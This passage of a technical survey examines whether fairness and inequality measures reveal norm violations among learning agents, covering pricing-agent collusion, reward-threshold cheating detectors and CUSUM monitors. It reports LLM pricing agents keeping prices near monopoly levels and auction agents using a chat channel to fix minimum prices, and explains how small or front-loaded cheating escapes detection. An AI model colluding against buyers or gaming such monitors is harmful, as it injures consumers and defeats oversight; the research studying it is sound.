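| The sellers, and the buyers as one party | 14 → 12 | 2 → 4 | 40 → 64 | 0.38 → 0 |
| The sellers and ten equal buyers | 14 → 12 | 1 → 0.4 | 4 → 0.002 | 0.12 → 0.50 |

If the observer counts only the sellers, collusion raises the total, the minimum and the product, and the Gini coefficient stays at 0. When the buyers are included, collusion lowers the total from 14 to 12. But if the observer counts all the buyers as a single party, the minimum, the product and the Gini coefficient still improve, because that party already had more than either seller. All four measures get worse only when the observer counts the ten buyers separately. Egalitarians and Rawlsians have a good reason to count them separately, since they care about how badly off each individual is, rather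 than each side of the market. The total has the advantage of being the same whether the buyers are counted together or separately.

From the sellers' point of view, high prices solve a social dilemma. Each seller gains by undercutting the other, but both earn less if both do so. Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperation as maximising the players' joint earnings, and by that definition the colluding sellers are cooperating. Like the restrained harvesters, they hold back for each other's benefit, and their restraint harms only the buyers.

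Membership can also change during a run. Suppose the unequal-skill group expels its slowest harvester and the other four gather as much as before. The total falls from 100 apples to 90, but the average return rises from 20 to 22.5, the minimum rises from 10 to 15, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.20 to 0.14. These last three measures improve only because the poorest agent is no longer counted. An observer of groups that can remove members, like those in Rehm's fishery, should keep counting the removed agents.

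### Pricing agents

Economists have studied pricing agents extensively, and they deal with the membership problem by reading the sellers' success as a warning. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, measured collusion by the average profit gain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per seller. $\pi^N$ is the profit at the competitive prices, where neither seller could gain in a single period by changing only its own price. $\pi^M$ is the profit each seller would earn if a monopolist set both prices. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion. It uses only the sellers' profits, but economists treat a high value as a sign of harm because they know that buyers are paying higher prices.

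In the main experiment, two sellers offered similar but not identical products and chose among 15 prices. Each used Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of the profit to expect from each price in each situation. Both could see the previous period's prices but could not communicate in any other way. Across a wide range of learning settings, the profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent. Learning typically took hundreds of thousands of periods.

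Language models reached high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran a similar market for 300 periods with two GPT-4 agents. Each agent saw the recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The instructions told it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. One version repeated the importance of profit, while another added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, and profits were close to monopoly level with the one that stressed profit.

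In a 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the instructions that stressed profit. The table gives averages for the last 50 periods:

| Case | Price | Profit per seller | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.29 | 0 |
| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2, told to focus on profit | 1.79 | 27.19 | 0.43 |
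| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.75 | 1 |

The newer model therefore colluded less profitably than GPT-4 had with the same instructions, but its prices were still well above the competitive level.

Later work shows that pricing depends heavily on how a firm sets up its agent. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market where products are identical and the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set one price every period could keep prices high. Agents that saw a summary of past results and chose a range of prices to draw from for the next 25 periods moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. When agents with different set-ups met, one sometimes held its price high while the other regularly undercut it, and both prices stayed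 above cost.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents, whereas agents in real markets differ. But differences do not always restore competition. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent given one set of instructions with an agent given the other, both still charged more than the competitive price. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) model sellers that rely on the same pre-trained model, which can itself make collusion easier.

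### High prices without an agreement

A high profit gain shows that buyers pay more than they would under competition, but not that the sellers have colluded. Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only when a scheme of rewards and punishments makes undercutting unprofitable. Sellers might instead charge too much because they have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more.

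They therefore tested whether high prices depended on the ability to punish. Agents that cared little about future profits had a gain of 16 per cent, compared with over 80 per cent in the standard set-up. About 12 points of that 16 could come from the coarse set of available prices. Agents with no memory of past prices also had only modest gains. In the standard set-up, the agents learned to answer a price cut with a period of low prices and then gradually return to high ones. This response is much stronger evidence of collusion than the profits alone.

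Fish and colleagues used a different test, resetting their simulations to an early period and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more than it would have with its own notes, which suggests a concern about retaliation helps keep prices up.

Simple algorithms can also reach high prices. In the market studied by Bichler and colleagues, most standard learning algorithms ended near the competitive price. The main exception was UCB, which favours options whose payoffs are still uncertain. Two UCB sellers stayed near the price ceiling, although each learned only from its own profits. Bichler and colleagues avoid calling their results "collusion" because of the word's legal meaning.

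Some harms may not violate any norm. Calvano and colleagues note that competition policy typically targets explicit agreements, so sellers that learn to keep prices high without communicating may break no rule. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, harming consumers without any agreement. By contrast, the forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes sellers that used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices, although their instructions mentioned only profit. The chat record is direct evidence of the sellers' conduct. In the other cases, an observer who counts the buyers' welfare can detect the harm but still has to decide whether it violates a norm.

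### How long to wait before comparing

Suppose two agents take turns receiving 10 points. The Gini coefficient for any single step is 0.5, because one agent receives 10 and the other receives 0. The coefficient for their total points is 0 after an even number of steps. After an odd number $k$, one agent is a turn ahead and the coefficient is $1/(2k)$, which is about 0.17 after three steps and 0.005 after 101.

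The sum avoids this problem because the total is the same whether an observer first adds across agents at each step or first adds up each agent's rewards over time. Maximin still has it, because the lowest reward at every step is 0, while the lowest average reward for any agent is 5.

A long window seems to solve the problem, but it can hide unfair delays. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, compare two ways to deliver 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. In one, country A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B gets the same in the last two. In the other, each country gets 10,000 a month. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses either way, but the Gini coefficient of the doses received so far is very different along the way:

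| Schedule | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Equal shipments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alamdari and colleagues propose several times at which to judge fairness. Long-term fairness considers only the end. Periodic fairness checks the running totals at regular intervals, and anytime fairness checks them at every step. Bounded fairness checks them when a chosen condition holds, such as after each million doses. If $U_t$ is the list of what everyone has received by step $t$, periodic fairness with interval $p$ is

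$$F = W\left(U_p,\ U_{2p},\ U_{3p},\ \dots\right)$$

The function $W$ combines the checks into one score, for example by averaging them. The average of the monthly Gini coefficients is 0.29 when country A goes first and 0 when shipments are equal.

A full record of the past becomes unwieldy over a long run, because a learner has to treat every possible history as a different situation. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes a compromise in which older rewards count for less. In a simple version, each agent has a fading score like the one Hughes and colleagues used, which keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of its value at every step. For the two agents taking turns, the Gini coefficient of these scores settles at

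$$G = \frac{1-\lambda}{2(1+\lambda)}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0, the observer sees only the present step and the coefficient is 0.5. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, it is about 0.03. If one agent took everything, the coefficient would be 0.5 for any $\lambda$, so fading scores can distinguish turn-taking from monopoly during the run.

The right time window for measuring fairness depends on how much waiting harms the agents. Two agents that can store apples lose little by taking turns of a hundred steps each. In Rehm's fishery, where agents could starve, equal totals over a whole run would not help an agent whose turn came too late. A Rawlsian, who compares prospects over a whole life, would object to a temporary disadvantage mainly if it lowered those prospects.

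An observer also has to decide when to start counting rewards. Cousins and colleagues give an example with two beneficiaries and two actions, each of which gives 1 point to one beneficiary and nothing to the other. Under maximin, the best fixed policy chooses each action half the time, although any single choice benefits only one of them. If the first beneficiary starts 1 point ahead and the discount factor is 0.9, the best policy chooses the action that favours the first beneficiary only 44 per cent of the time, which gives both the same discounted return. An observer who started counting after the initial advantage would see a bias against the first beneficiary, although the policy was making up for that advantage.

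### Measuring turn-taking

Some researchers have developed measures of the order in which agents receive rewards. Papadopoulos's thesis (2020), *Study of Turn-Taking Coordination for n-agents*, argued that an outcome can be fair and efficient without the agents taking regular turns. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *The Coordination Gap* using the Honey-Jar Game, in which agents race to a single prize in each episode. An agent that arrives alone gets 100 points. If several but not all arrive together, each gets a smaller reward, and if all arrive together, none gets a reward.

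Their ideal is Perfect Alternation, in which each of $n$ agents wins alone exactly once in every run of $n$ consecutive episodes. They propose six scores for how close a group comes to it. The main one gives each window of $n$ episodes a value

$$\beta = \left(\frac{f}{\tau}\right)^2 \cdot \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}(n - Y_\ell)}{n(n-1)}$$

and averages it over all overlapping windows. Here $f$ is the number of different agents that reach the prize during the window, $\tau$ is the total number of arrivals, and $Y_\ell$ is the number of arrivals in episode $\ell$. The first factor falls when the same agents keep arriving, and the second falls when agents collide.

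Suppose three agents produce the sequence A, B, C, then a tie between A and B, then C, then A. The first window has three different winners and no ties, so $\beta$ is 1. The second window, B, C and the tie, has three different agents but four arrivals, so the first factor is (3/4)², or 0.56. The second factor is 5/6, so $\beta$ is 0.47. The last two windows have the same value, and the average over all four is 0.60.

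Papadopoulos and colleagues trained groups of Q-learning agents and compared them with agents that moved at random. They computed reward fairness by dividing the lowest total payoff by the highest, leaving out agents that earned nothing. Five trained agents scored 0.96 on reward fairness but 0.06 on alternation, while random agents scored 0.24 on alternation. Access to the prize was more concentrated among the trained agents than among the random ones. Ten trained agents that could see who won the previous episode coordinated about as well as a group in which two agents take perfect turns and the other eight get nothing.

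An agent that lets another win benefits only if its own turn comes several episodes later, and these simple learners rarely learn this connection. Papadopoulos and colleagues leave open whether more advanced algorithms would do better, though a quick test with three agents and a neural-network version of Q-learning gave similar results. Part of the contrast also comes from the fairness measure, since reward fairness leaves out any agent that earned nothing, whereas a Gini coefficient over all the agents would include it.

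Agents can have equal shares and still get a low alternation score. If two agents repeatedly win in the order A, B, B, A, each wins once in every non-overlapping pair of episodes, and neither gets more than one win ahead. Yet half of the overlapping two-episode windows contain the same winner twice, and the long-run score is only 0.63. This order breaks a norm if the group requires strict turns, but not if it requires only equal shares every two episodes.

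## Whether a fall in rewards shows that a partner is cheating

An agent that can see neither its partner's actions nor its partner's rewards can't measure inequality, and it can judge whether the partner is cheating only from its own rewards. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) tested whether those rewards are enough evidence. The method starts from tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Because tit-for-tat works only if the agent can see that move, the paper's agent instead cooperates while it earns roughly what it would earn with a cooperative partner.

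### A threshold between two expected rewards

The method, consequentialist conditional cooperation, has four steps:

1. Train a cooperative policy by rewarding each agent with the sum of both agents' rewards, and a selfish policy by rewarding each agent only with its own.
2. Simulate games between two cooperators, and games between a cooperator and a selfish partner.
3. Set a threshold between the cooperator's average rewards in the two pairings.
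4. In the real game, follow the cooperative policy while the agent's own average reward is above the threshold, and the selfish policy otherwise.

The threshold is

$$T = (1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD}$$

where $\rho_{CC}$ is the cooperator's average reward per step with a cooperative partner, $\rho_{CD}$ is its average with a selfish one, and $\alpha$ is the agent's leniency, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent expects 2 points per step with a cooperator and 1 with a defector, and its leniency is 0.2. The threshold is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. If the agent has only 170 points after 100 steps, it acts selfishly until its average is back above 1.8. The partner can speed this up by letting the agent earn extra, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

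Each agent compares its rewards with what it would have earned if its partners had cooperated, so differences in skill need not cause false alarms. In the four harvests, the slowest harvester gathers 10 apples even though everyone follows the norm. If its simulations reflected its own speed, it would expect about 10 apples and suspect nobody.

In a short game, bad luck can make a cooperative partner look selfish. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore compute a separate threshold for each step, and replace the average total from the cooperative simulations with a low percentile. With the 10th percentile, one in ten simulated cooperative games has a lower total at that step. The table continues the example with invented amounts of luck:

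| Steps played | Average total with a cooperator | 10th percentile with a cooperator | Average total with a defector | Threshold | Threshold per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 16 | 10 | 14.8 | 1.48 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,960 | 1,000 | 1,768 | 1.77 |

Luck tends to even out over a long game, so the percentile mainly prevents false alarms early on, while leniency matters throughout. Raising leniency to 0.5 would lower the long-run threshold to 1.5, which would protect more unlucky cooperators but let a partner take up to half a point per step without a response. A lower percentile or more leniency means fewer false alarms but more missed violations.

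### What the threshold guarantees

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two results about games that go on indefinitely. If the partner always cooperates, the agent eventually stops acting selfishly, and both earn the average reward of full cooperation. If the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's long-run average reward below the threshold, the agent stays selfish, and the partner earns no more than it would if both were selfish, which is less than it would earn by cooperating.

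A partner that cheats only a little escapes this penalty. In the example, if the partner acts selfishly in one step out of ten and the agent's rewards fall in proportion, the agent averages 1.9 points and never responds. The proof also doesn't cover a partner whose goal is to do damage, even if it earns less by doing so.

Both results require the game to be ergodic in its rewards, meaning that for any pair of policies, each agent's average reward settles at a level that does not depend on where the game started or on early luck. The commons game fails this condition within an episode, because a patch that agents strip bare never regrows. An agent that lost its patch in an early accident could earn little for the rest of the episode however well its partner behaved, and it would keep treating the partner as a cheat.

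The result about cooperative partners also assumes that the agent loses nothing by sometimes acting selfishly towards a cooperator. Under this assumption, a false alarm corrects itself because the agent's rewards raise its average back above the threshold. But the innocent partner may lose rewards while this happens.

Counting rewards from the start of the game also lets a partner build up credit. After $n$ steps at 2 points each, the agent's total is $0.2n$ above the threshold of 1.8 per step. If the partner then turns completely selfish, the agent earns 1 point per step and the surplus shrinks by 0.8 points per step. The agent therefore takes $n/4$ steps to respond, so a partner that has cooperated for 1,000 steps can cheat for the next 250.

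### Fishing across a lake

The first test was Fishery, a game in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and see only their own side. Young fish appear on each side and are worth 1 point. If nobody catches them, they swim across and mature, and are then worth 3 points to the agent there. A cooperator leaves the young fish alone. If an agent's partner catches them instead, the agent can't see it happen, but fewer mature fish reach its side.

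Peysakhovich and Lerer used a leniency of 0.05 and the 10th percentile. Reward totals from games between cooperators mostly stayed above the threshold, while a cooperator's totals against a selfish partner mostly fell below it after a short time. Agents using the threshold kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly stopped selfish partners from fully exploiting them. They also did well when paired with each other.

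This is strong evidence that an agent can detect cheating it never sees, but Fishery suits the method. Each young fish that a selfish partner takes leaves the other agent one fewer mature fish, so the harm is frequent and comes in small, similar amounts.

### Judging each act by its expected effect

Where an agent can see its partner's actions, it can estimate their effects before any harm occurs. Lerer and Peysakhovich had already built such a method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. It uses the same two kinds of policy. When the partner departs from the action that the cooperative policy recommends, the agent simulates many continuations of the game, half from the partner's actual action and half from the recommended one. The difference in the partner's average reward is called the debit:

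$$D_t = Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_t, a^C_t)$$

$Q$ is the partner's expected reward from state $s_t$ onwards if both agents cooperate after this step, $a_t$ is the partner's action, and $a^C_t$ is the recommended action. The agent adds up the debits. Once the total passes a threshold, it acts selfishly for long enough that the partner should lose more than it gained, and then cooperates again.

An unfamiliar action doesn't count against the partner if it has the same expected effect as the recommended one, which matters because two agents can learn different ways of cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried a stricter rule, Grim Trigger, under which an agent becomes permanently selfish after any departure from the recommended action. They compared it with approximate Markov tit-for-tat in Coins, where taking any coin earns 1 point but taking one of the other player's colour takes 2 points from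 that player. Two unconditional cooperators scored 68 each, and two tit-for-tat agents scored 63. Two Grim Trigger agents scored only 2, the same as two selfish agents, because they treated harmless differences as defection.

### Two games of Pong

Peysakhovich and Lerer compared the reward threshold with approximate Markov tit-for-tat in a version of the video game Pong, in which scoring a point earns 1 and costs the other player 2. Cooperators gently hit the ball back and forth without trying to score. Two of the comparison scores are

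$$\text{Safety}(X) = S_1(X, D) - S_1(D, D)$$

$$\text{Incentive}(X) = S_2(X, C) - S_2(X, D)$$

$S_1$ and $S_2$ are the average total rewards of the first and second player. $C$ always cooperates, $D$ is always selfish, and $X$ is the method under test. Safety compares how $X$ does against a selfish partner with how a selfish agent would do in its place, so a large negative value means that the partner exploits $X$. Incentive is how much more a partner gets by cooperating with $X$ than by being selfish, so a negative value means that the partner does better by being selfish.

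In a second, risky version of the game, a player who concedes a point loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is still 2. The table also shows what each method scores when paired with itself:

| Method | Standard: with itself | Standard: safety | Standard: incentive | Risky: with itself | Risky: safety | Risky: incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
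| Always selfish | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| Reward threshold | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In the standard game, the reward threshold did slightly better than approximate Markov tit-for-tat on all three scores, and it needs much less computation. Its small lead in safety is not decisive, because approximate Markov tit-for-tat had scored −1 on safety in its original test, which used the same trained policies.

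In the risky game, the threshold no longer deterred cheating, and a selfish partner earned 5.7 points more than a cooperative one. The chance that a cheat can score six points without causing any loss is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. Until the first loss, the agent's rewards look the same as with a cooperator, so it keeps cooperating. A loss takes 20 points at once, and by then the agent can't prevent it. The games' 1,000 steps were too few for the averages to become reliable. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat need not wait for a loss, because it counts the expected effect of each act as the partner acts.

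However, approximate Markov tit-for-tat did badly when neither agent set out to cheat. Paired with itself in the risky game, it scored −3.6, closer to the score of two selfish agents than to that of two cooperators, probably because of false alarms. Simulated continuations vary widely when losses are rare and large, and Peysakhovich and Lerer note that the method then needs large batches of them. The reward threshold scored −0.2 when paired with itself, so it sustained cooperation better, but it missed more cheating.

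### Fair dice and unfair splits

Peysakhovich and Lerer also describe a case in which a single outcome is misleading even though the partner's choice is visible. In the random dictator game, one player divides some money by choosing one of two dice and rolling it. The fair die usually gives an even split and the unfair die usually gives an uneven one, but either die can produce either result. An agent that judges by outcomes treats its partner as a defector after any uneven split, even if the partner rolled the fair die.

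People make a similar mistake. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), the first player chose one of three dice, which favoured a selfish, a fair or a generous split of 10 dollars. The second player could then add up to 9 dollars to the first player's money or take up to 9 away, at no personal cost. On average, the response was 4.29 dollars lower after a selfish split than after a fair one, but only 1.47 dollars lower when the first player had chosen the selfish die rather than the fair one. Of the 30 people who responded, 11 considered only the outcome and none considered only the choice of die. Some of the effect of the split was dislike of unequal shares, since a selfish split lowered the response by 2.17 dollars even when the first player had no choice of die.

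How people judge a partner also depends on how they can respond. In *To Punish or to Leave*, Martin and Cushman (2015) ran a version with two dice. When people could punish or reward a partner, 14 of 31 considered which die the partner chose, and 14 considered the outcome. When they could instead switch to a new partner, 24 of 31 considered the die and only 8 the outcome. Martin and Cushman suggest that punishing bad outcomes can teach others to avoid them, while a person's intentions are a better guide to future behaviour. An observer who wants to know whether someone broke a norm against selfish choices should likewise look at the die.

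If the observer can't see the die, the split is still evidence of which die the partner chose. Martin and Cushman's selfish die gave an uneven split two times out of three, and their fair die one time out of three. If half of all partners choose the selfish die, one uneven split raises the probability that a partner chose it from 50 to 67 per cent. Three uneven splits raise it to 89 per cent, provided the partner always uses the same die. The probability also depends on how common selfish choices are. In the version with punishment, 23 of 28 people chose the selfish die, and in a group like that, a single uneven split raises the probability to about 90 per cent.

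### Bad seasons

More rounds do not help when the bad luck is permanent. Suppose two cooperators normally earn 2 points each per step, while a cheat earns 3 and its victim 1. An unseen change in the environment can halve or double everyone's rewards for the whole game:

| Season | Two cooperators | Victim and cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| Bad | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Good | 4 and 4 | 2 and 6 |

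An agent with a threshold of 1.8 would suspect an innocent partner in the bad season and miss the cheat in the good one. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest that inequality is a better signal when a lasting shock affects both agents equally. In both seasons, the ratio of the partner's reward to the agent's own is 1 if both cooperate and 3 if the partner cheats. If the shock instead took one point from each agent, the difference between their rewards would be the right measure, because it would stay the same while the ratio changed. Peysakhovich and Lerer did not test this suggestion in their experiments.

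To use inequality as a signal, an agent must know or estimate what its partner earns. Mohamed and colleagues showed that agents can do this by learning a model of their own rewards and applying it to what others observe and do. The estimates were weakest in Commons Harvest, because the large penalty linked to the beam dominated the model. The method needs the partner's observations and actions, so it is of little use when the partner is out of sight, and an agent that has this information could also check its partner's conduct directly.

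### Newer methods that watch the partner

Several methods from 2026 also have agents respond to losses, but they rely on seeing the partner's actions as well as on rewards. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, built an agent that learns a cooperative and an adversarial policy while it plays, without access to its partner's rewards. At each step it estimates the shortfall $\delta_t$, which is the value it would expect from a cooperative partner minus the value it expects given what the partner actually did. It keeps a running sum:

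$$G_t = \max(0,\ G_{t-1} + \delta_t)$$

When $G_t$ passes a limit, the agent follows its adversarial policy for a fixed number of steps, resets the sum to 0 and cooperates again. Because the sum never falls below 0, a partner can't build up credit by cooperating. If each selfish act lowers the agent's reward by 1 point and the limit is 10, the agent responds after about ten such acts in a row, however long the partner had cooperated before.

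Morri and colleagues paired this agent with a selfish learner trained with PPO. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always cooperated earned 0.7 points per round while the learner earned 3.7. With the switching rule, the pair earned a total of 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for a pair of PPO learners.

The rule was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Clean Up. The learner cleaned more when its partner could switch, but the pair's total reward was 16, compared with 18 when the partner always cooperated. The runs varied too much to show whether this difference was real. The switching agent also tried to zap its partner about twice as often. Two agents in this game need to divide the work, so a shortfall can come from poor coordination as well as cheating.

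*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) trains a network to predict which of a partner's possible actions would most harm an agent's own reward. An action counts as defection if the network gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. Since the probabilities add up to 1, at least one action counts as defection unless all are equally probable. The agent could therefore label its partner a defector even when every available action is permissible, for example when a quicker partner picks a nearby apple.

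Agents that can send each other messages have another way to recognise accidents. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) studies language-model agents in games where noise sometimes changes an agent's intended move. Agents with one of the test personas returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9 per cent of the time without messages and 22 per cent of the time with them, because honest statements about planned moves helped partners tell accidents from exploitation. Agents with another persona defected almost all the time whether or not they could send messages, so a partner would be wrong to forgive every defection that comes with a friendly message.

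### More than one suspect

Morri and colleagues limited their method to two players because with only one partner, it is clear whom to blame for a defection. In the exclusion harvest, each of the four excluded agents gets 15 apples instead of 20. An excluded agent can tell from its rewards that something is wrong, but not which of the others is responsible. If all four responded by over-harvesting, they would harm one another as well as the excluder. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that even with a single partner, an agent has to weigh the deterrent effect of punishment against the losses it causes.

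*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical solution to a related problem. A few AI systems each advise many clients, who play games against one another. The systems can observe how often players choose each action, but not which system advised whom. If 1 per cent too many players choose a forbidden action, the excess shows that some system has deviated, but not which one.

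In their solution, the systems take turns being under review. The reviewed system makes occasional test moves at random times that the others can't predict. The others know how many clients it has, so they know how large a change it could cause alone. If another system deviates during a test, the combined change is too large for the reviewed system to have caused, so the others clear the reviewed system and review the next one. If changes occur more often than the tests would explain but are never too large for the reviewed system to have caused alone, the others punish it for a set period. Shaki and colleagues prove that this can sustain cooperation while leaving systems almost nothing to gain from cheating.

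The proof assumes that the population is so large that chance doesn't affect how often players choose each action, and that everyone knows each system's share of the clients. The systems also learn from players' actions. A few agents that observe only a fall in their own rewards have much less information.

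## Whether a rise in inequality shows that a norm was broken

A supervisor that sees every agent's rewards can measure how unequal they are and raise an alarm when inequality grows. Alqithami built the Adaptive Accountability Framework, which can work this way, and tested it in simulations that also counted how often agents broke a rule, so inequality can be compared directly with violations.

### A detector for lasting rises

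A group's Gini coefficient varies from step to step even when nobody's behaviour has changed. The framework therefore uses CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a method that E. S. Page published in 1954, which responds to lasting rises and mostly ignores brief ones. At each step, the detector updates a running sum:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + Z_t - \mu_0 - \delta)$$

Here $Z_t$ is the Gini coefficient of the agents' rewards at step $t$, $\mu_0$ is its usual level, and $\delta$ is a margin for small fluctuations. When the sum passes a threshold $h$, the detector raises an alarm and resets the sum to 0.

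Suppose the baseline is 0.15, the margin 0.02 and the threshold 0.18. If the Gini coefficient rises to 0.22 and stays there, each step adds 0.05 to the running sum. The sum is 0.15 after three steps and 0.20 after four, so the alarm goes off at the fourth step. A single step at 0.30 would add only 0.13, and the sum would then shrink by 0.02 per step once the coefficient returned to 0.15. Smaller rises take longer to detect. A lasting rise of 0.03 sets off the alarm after 19 steps, and a rise of 0.02 or less never does.

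Comparing a group with its own past helps when no single limit suits every game, as with Clean Up and Liar's Bar. In Zeng and Rudzicz's experiments, alliances with secret hints raised the Gini coefficient by 0.151 in Clean Up and by 0.047 in Liar's Bar. If Clean Up and Liar's Bar had separate baselines and each game played counted as one step, the detector would flag the Clean Up alliance in its second game and the Liar's Bar alliance in its seventh. This assumes that every game is as unequal as the accumulated scores, though Zeng and Rudzicz did find the same ordering of conditions when they averaged the coefficient over single games.

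The next table shows the detector's results for the four harvests, with each episode counted as one step and the margin and threshold unchanged. The baseline is the group's coefficient before the change.

| Change in the group | Gini coefficient | Alarm | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint to exclusion | 0 → 0.30 | First episode | By one agent |
| Unequal skill to exclusion | 0.20 → 0.30 | Third episode | By one agent |
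| Restraint to unequal skill | 0 → 0.20 | Second episode | None |
| Restraint to collapse | 0 → 0 | Never | By all five agents |
| Unequal skill to collapse | 0.20 → 0 | Never | By all five agents |

The detector correctly ignores differences in skill that existed from the start, because its baseline includes them. But it gives a false alarm if some agents learn to harvest faster during the run, which is common among learning agents. It also misses every collapse, because agents that over-harvest equally never push the coefficient above its baseline. A second running sum for falls in inequality would detect a change from unequal shares, caused by skill, to collapse. But it would also go off if the faster agents began giving apples to the slower ones, and it would still miss a collapse that began from equal shares.

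### Violations and inequality side by side

Alqithami used two games and ran 87,480 simulations in all, with 10 to 100 agents in the main experiments. In the resource-sharing game, agents request units from a pool of 100. If they request more than the pool holds, the system scales the requests down:

$$a_i = \frac{q_i^{\,c}}{\sum_j q_j^{\,c}} \times 100$$

Agent $i$ requests $q_i$ units and gets $a_i$. When the exponent $c$ is 1, each agent's share is proportional to its request. A request above a set level counts as a violation, regardless of how much the agent gets or how unequal the group is. The violation rate therefore measures conduct, so comparing inequality with it is a fair test of whether inequality reveals misconduct.

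The table gives the results for 50 agents, none of them hostile, with $c = 1$. Ordinary training uses PPO, and the hard limit reduces any request above the permitted level.

| Method | Share of requests that were violations | Gini coefficient of allocations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.754 | 0.141 |
| Adaptive Accountability Framework | 0.626 | 0.156 |
| Hard limit on requests | 0 | 0.103 |

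Compared with ordinary training, the hard limit reduced both violations and inequality. The framework also reduced violations, but it increased inequality. Someone who looked only at the Gini coefficient would have concluded that the framework made the agents' conduct slightly worse.

The level of inequality is as misleading as changes in it. The group with ordinary training had an average Gini coefficient well below 0.3, the limit in Alqithami's example norm, although three-quarters of its requests were violations.

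The group's total would not have revealed the violations either. In Alqithami's set-up, an agent's reward is its allocation, minus a penalty for each violation (0.2 here), plus 0.3 times the average allocation. If 50 agents always use up the pool, the average allocation is 2 units and the average reward is 2.6 − 0.2 × (violation rate). That gives 2.449 for ordinary training and 2.475 for the framework, matching the figures Alqithami reports. The agents therefore shared out the same number of units in both cases, and welfare differed only because of the penalties.

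In the public-goods game, agents decide how much to contribute to a return that benefits everyone. With 50 agents, the violation rate was 0.311 after ordinary training, 0.268 with the framework and 0 with a hard limit. The Gini coefficients of rewards were 0.073, 0.071 and 0.070 respectively. Here inequality and violations fell together, but removing every violation lowered the coefficient by only 0.003. With the margin of 0.02 from the example above, the detector would not have flagged the change if all those violations had come back.

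Alqithami also trained agents with a version of PPO meant to reduce inequality. In the public-goods game, these agents had the same violation rates as agents given ordinary training at every group size, and the Gini coefficient did not change either. Because the method did not make these groups more equal, the comparison can't show how greater equality would have affected compliance.

### More violators, less inequality

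A calculation suggests why violations and inequality can move in opposite directions. Suppose ten agents share the pool of 100 units in proportion to their requests. Agents that follow the rule request 10 units each, and agents that break it request 60 each.

| Agents breaking the rule | Each violator gets | Each of the others gets | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 6.7 | 0.30 |
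| 3 | 24 | 4 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 17.1 | 2.9 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 13.3 | 2.2 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 10.9 | 1.8 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 10 | – | 0 |

The first violator gains a lot at the others' expense, and inequality rises sharply. As more agents break the rule, they compete mainly with one another and the advantage shrinks. When all ten request 60 units, each gets the same 10 units as when all ten followed the rule.

So when most agents break the rule, stopping a few of them raises the Gini coefficient, while stopping all of them lowers it. This fits the results for 50 agents, where the framework stopped about a sixth of the violations and the hard limit stopped all of them. Alqithami does not test this explanation, and the real agents' requests varied more than those in the example.

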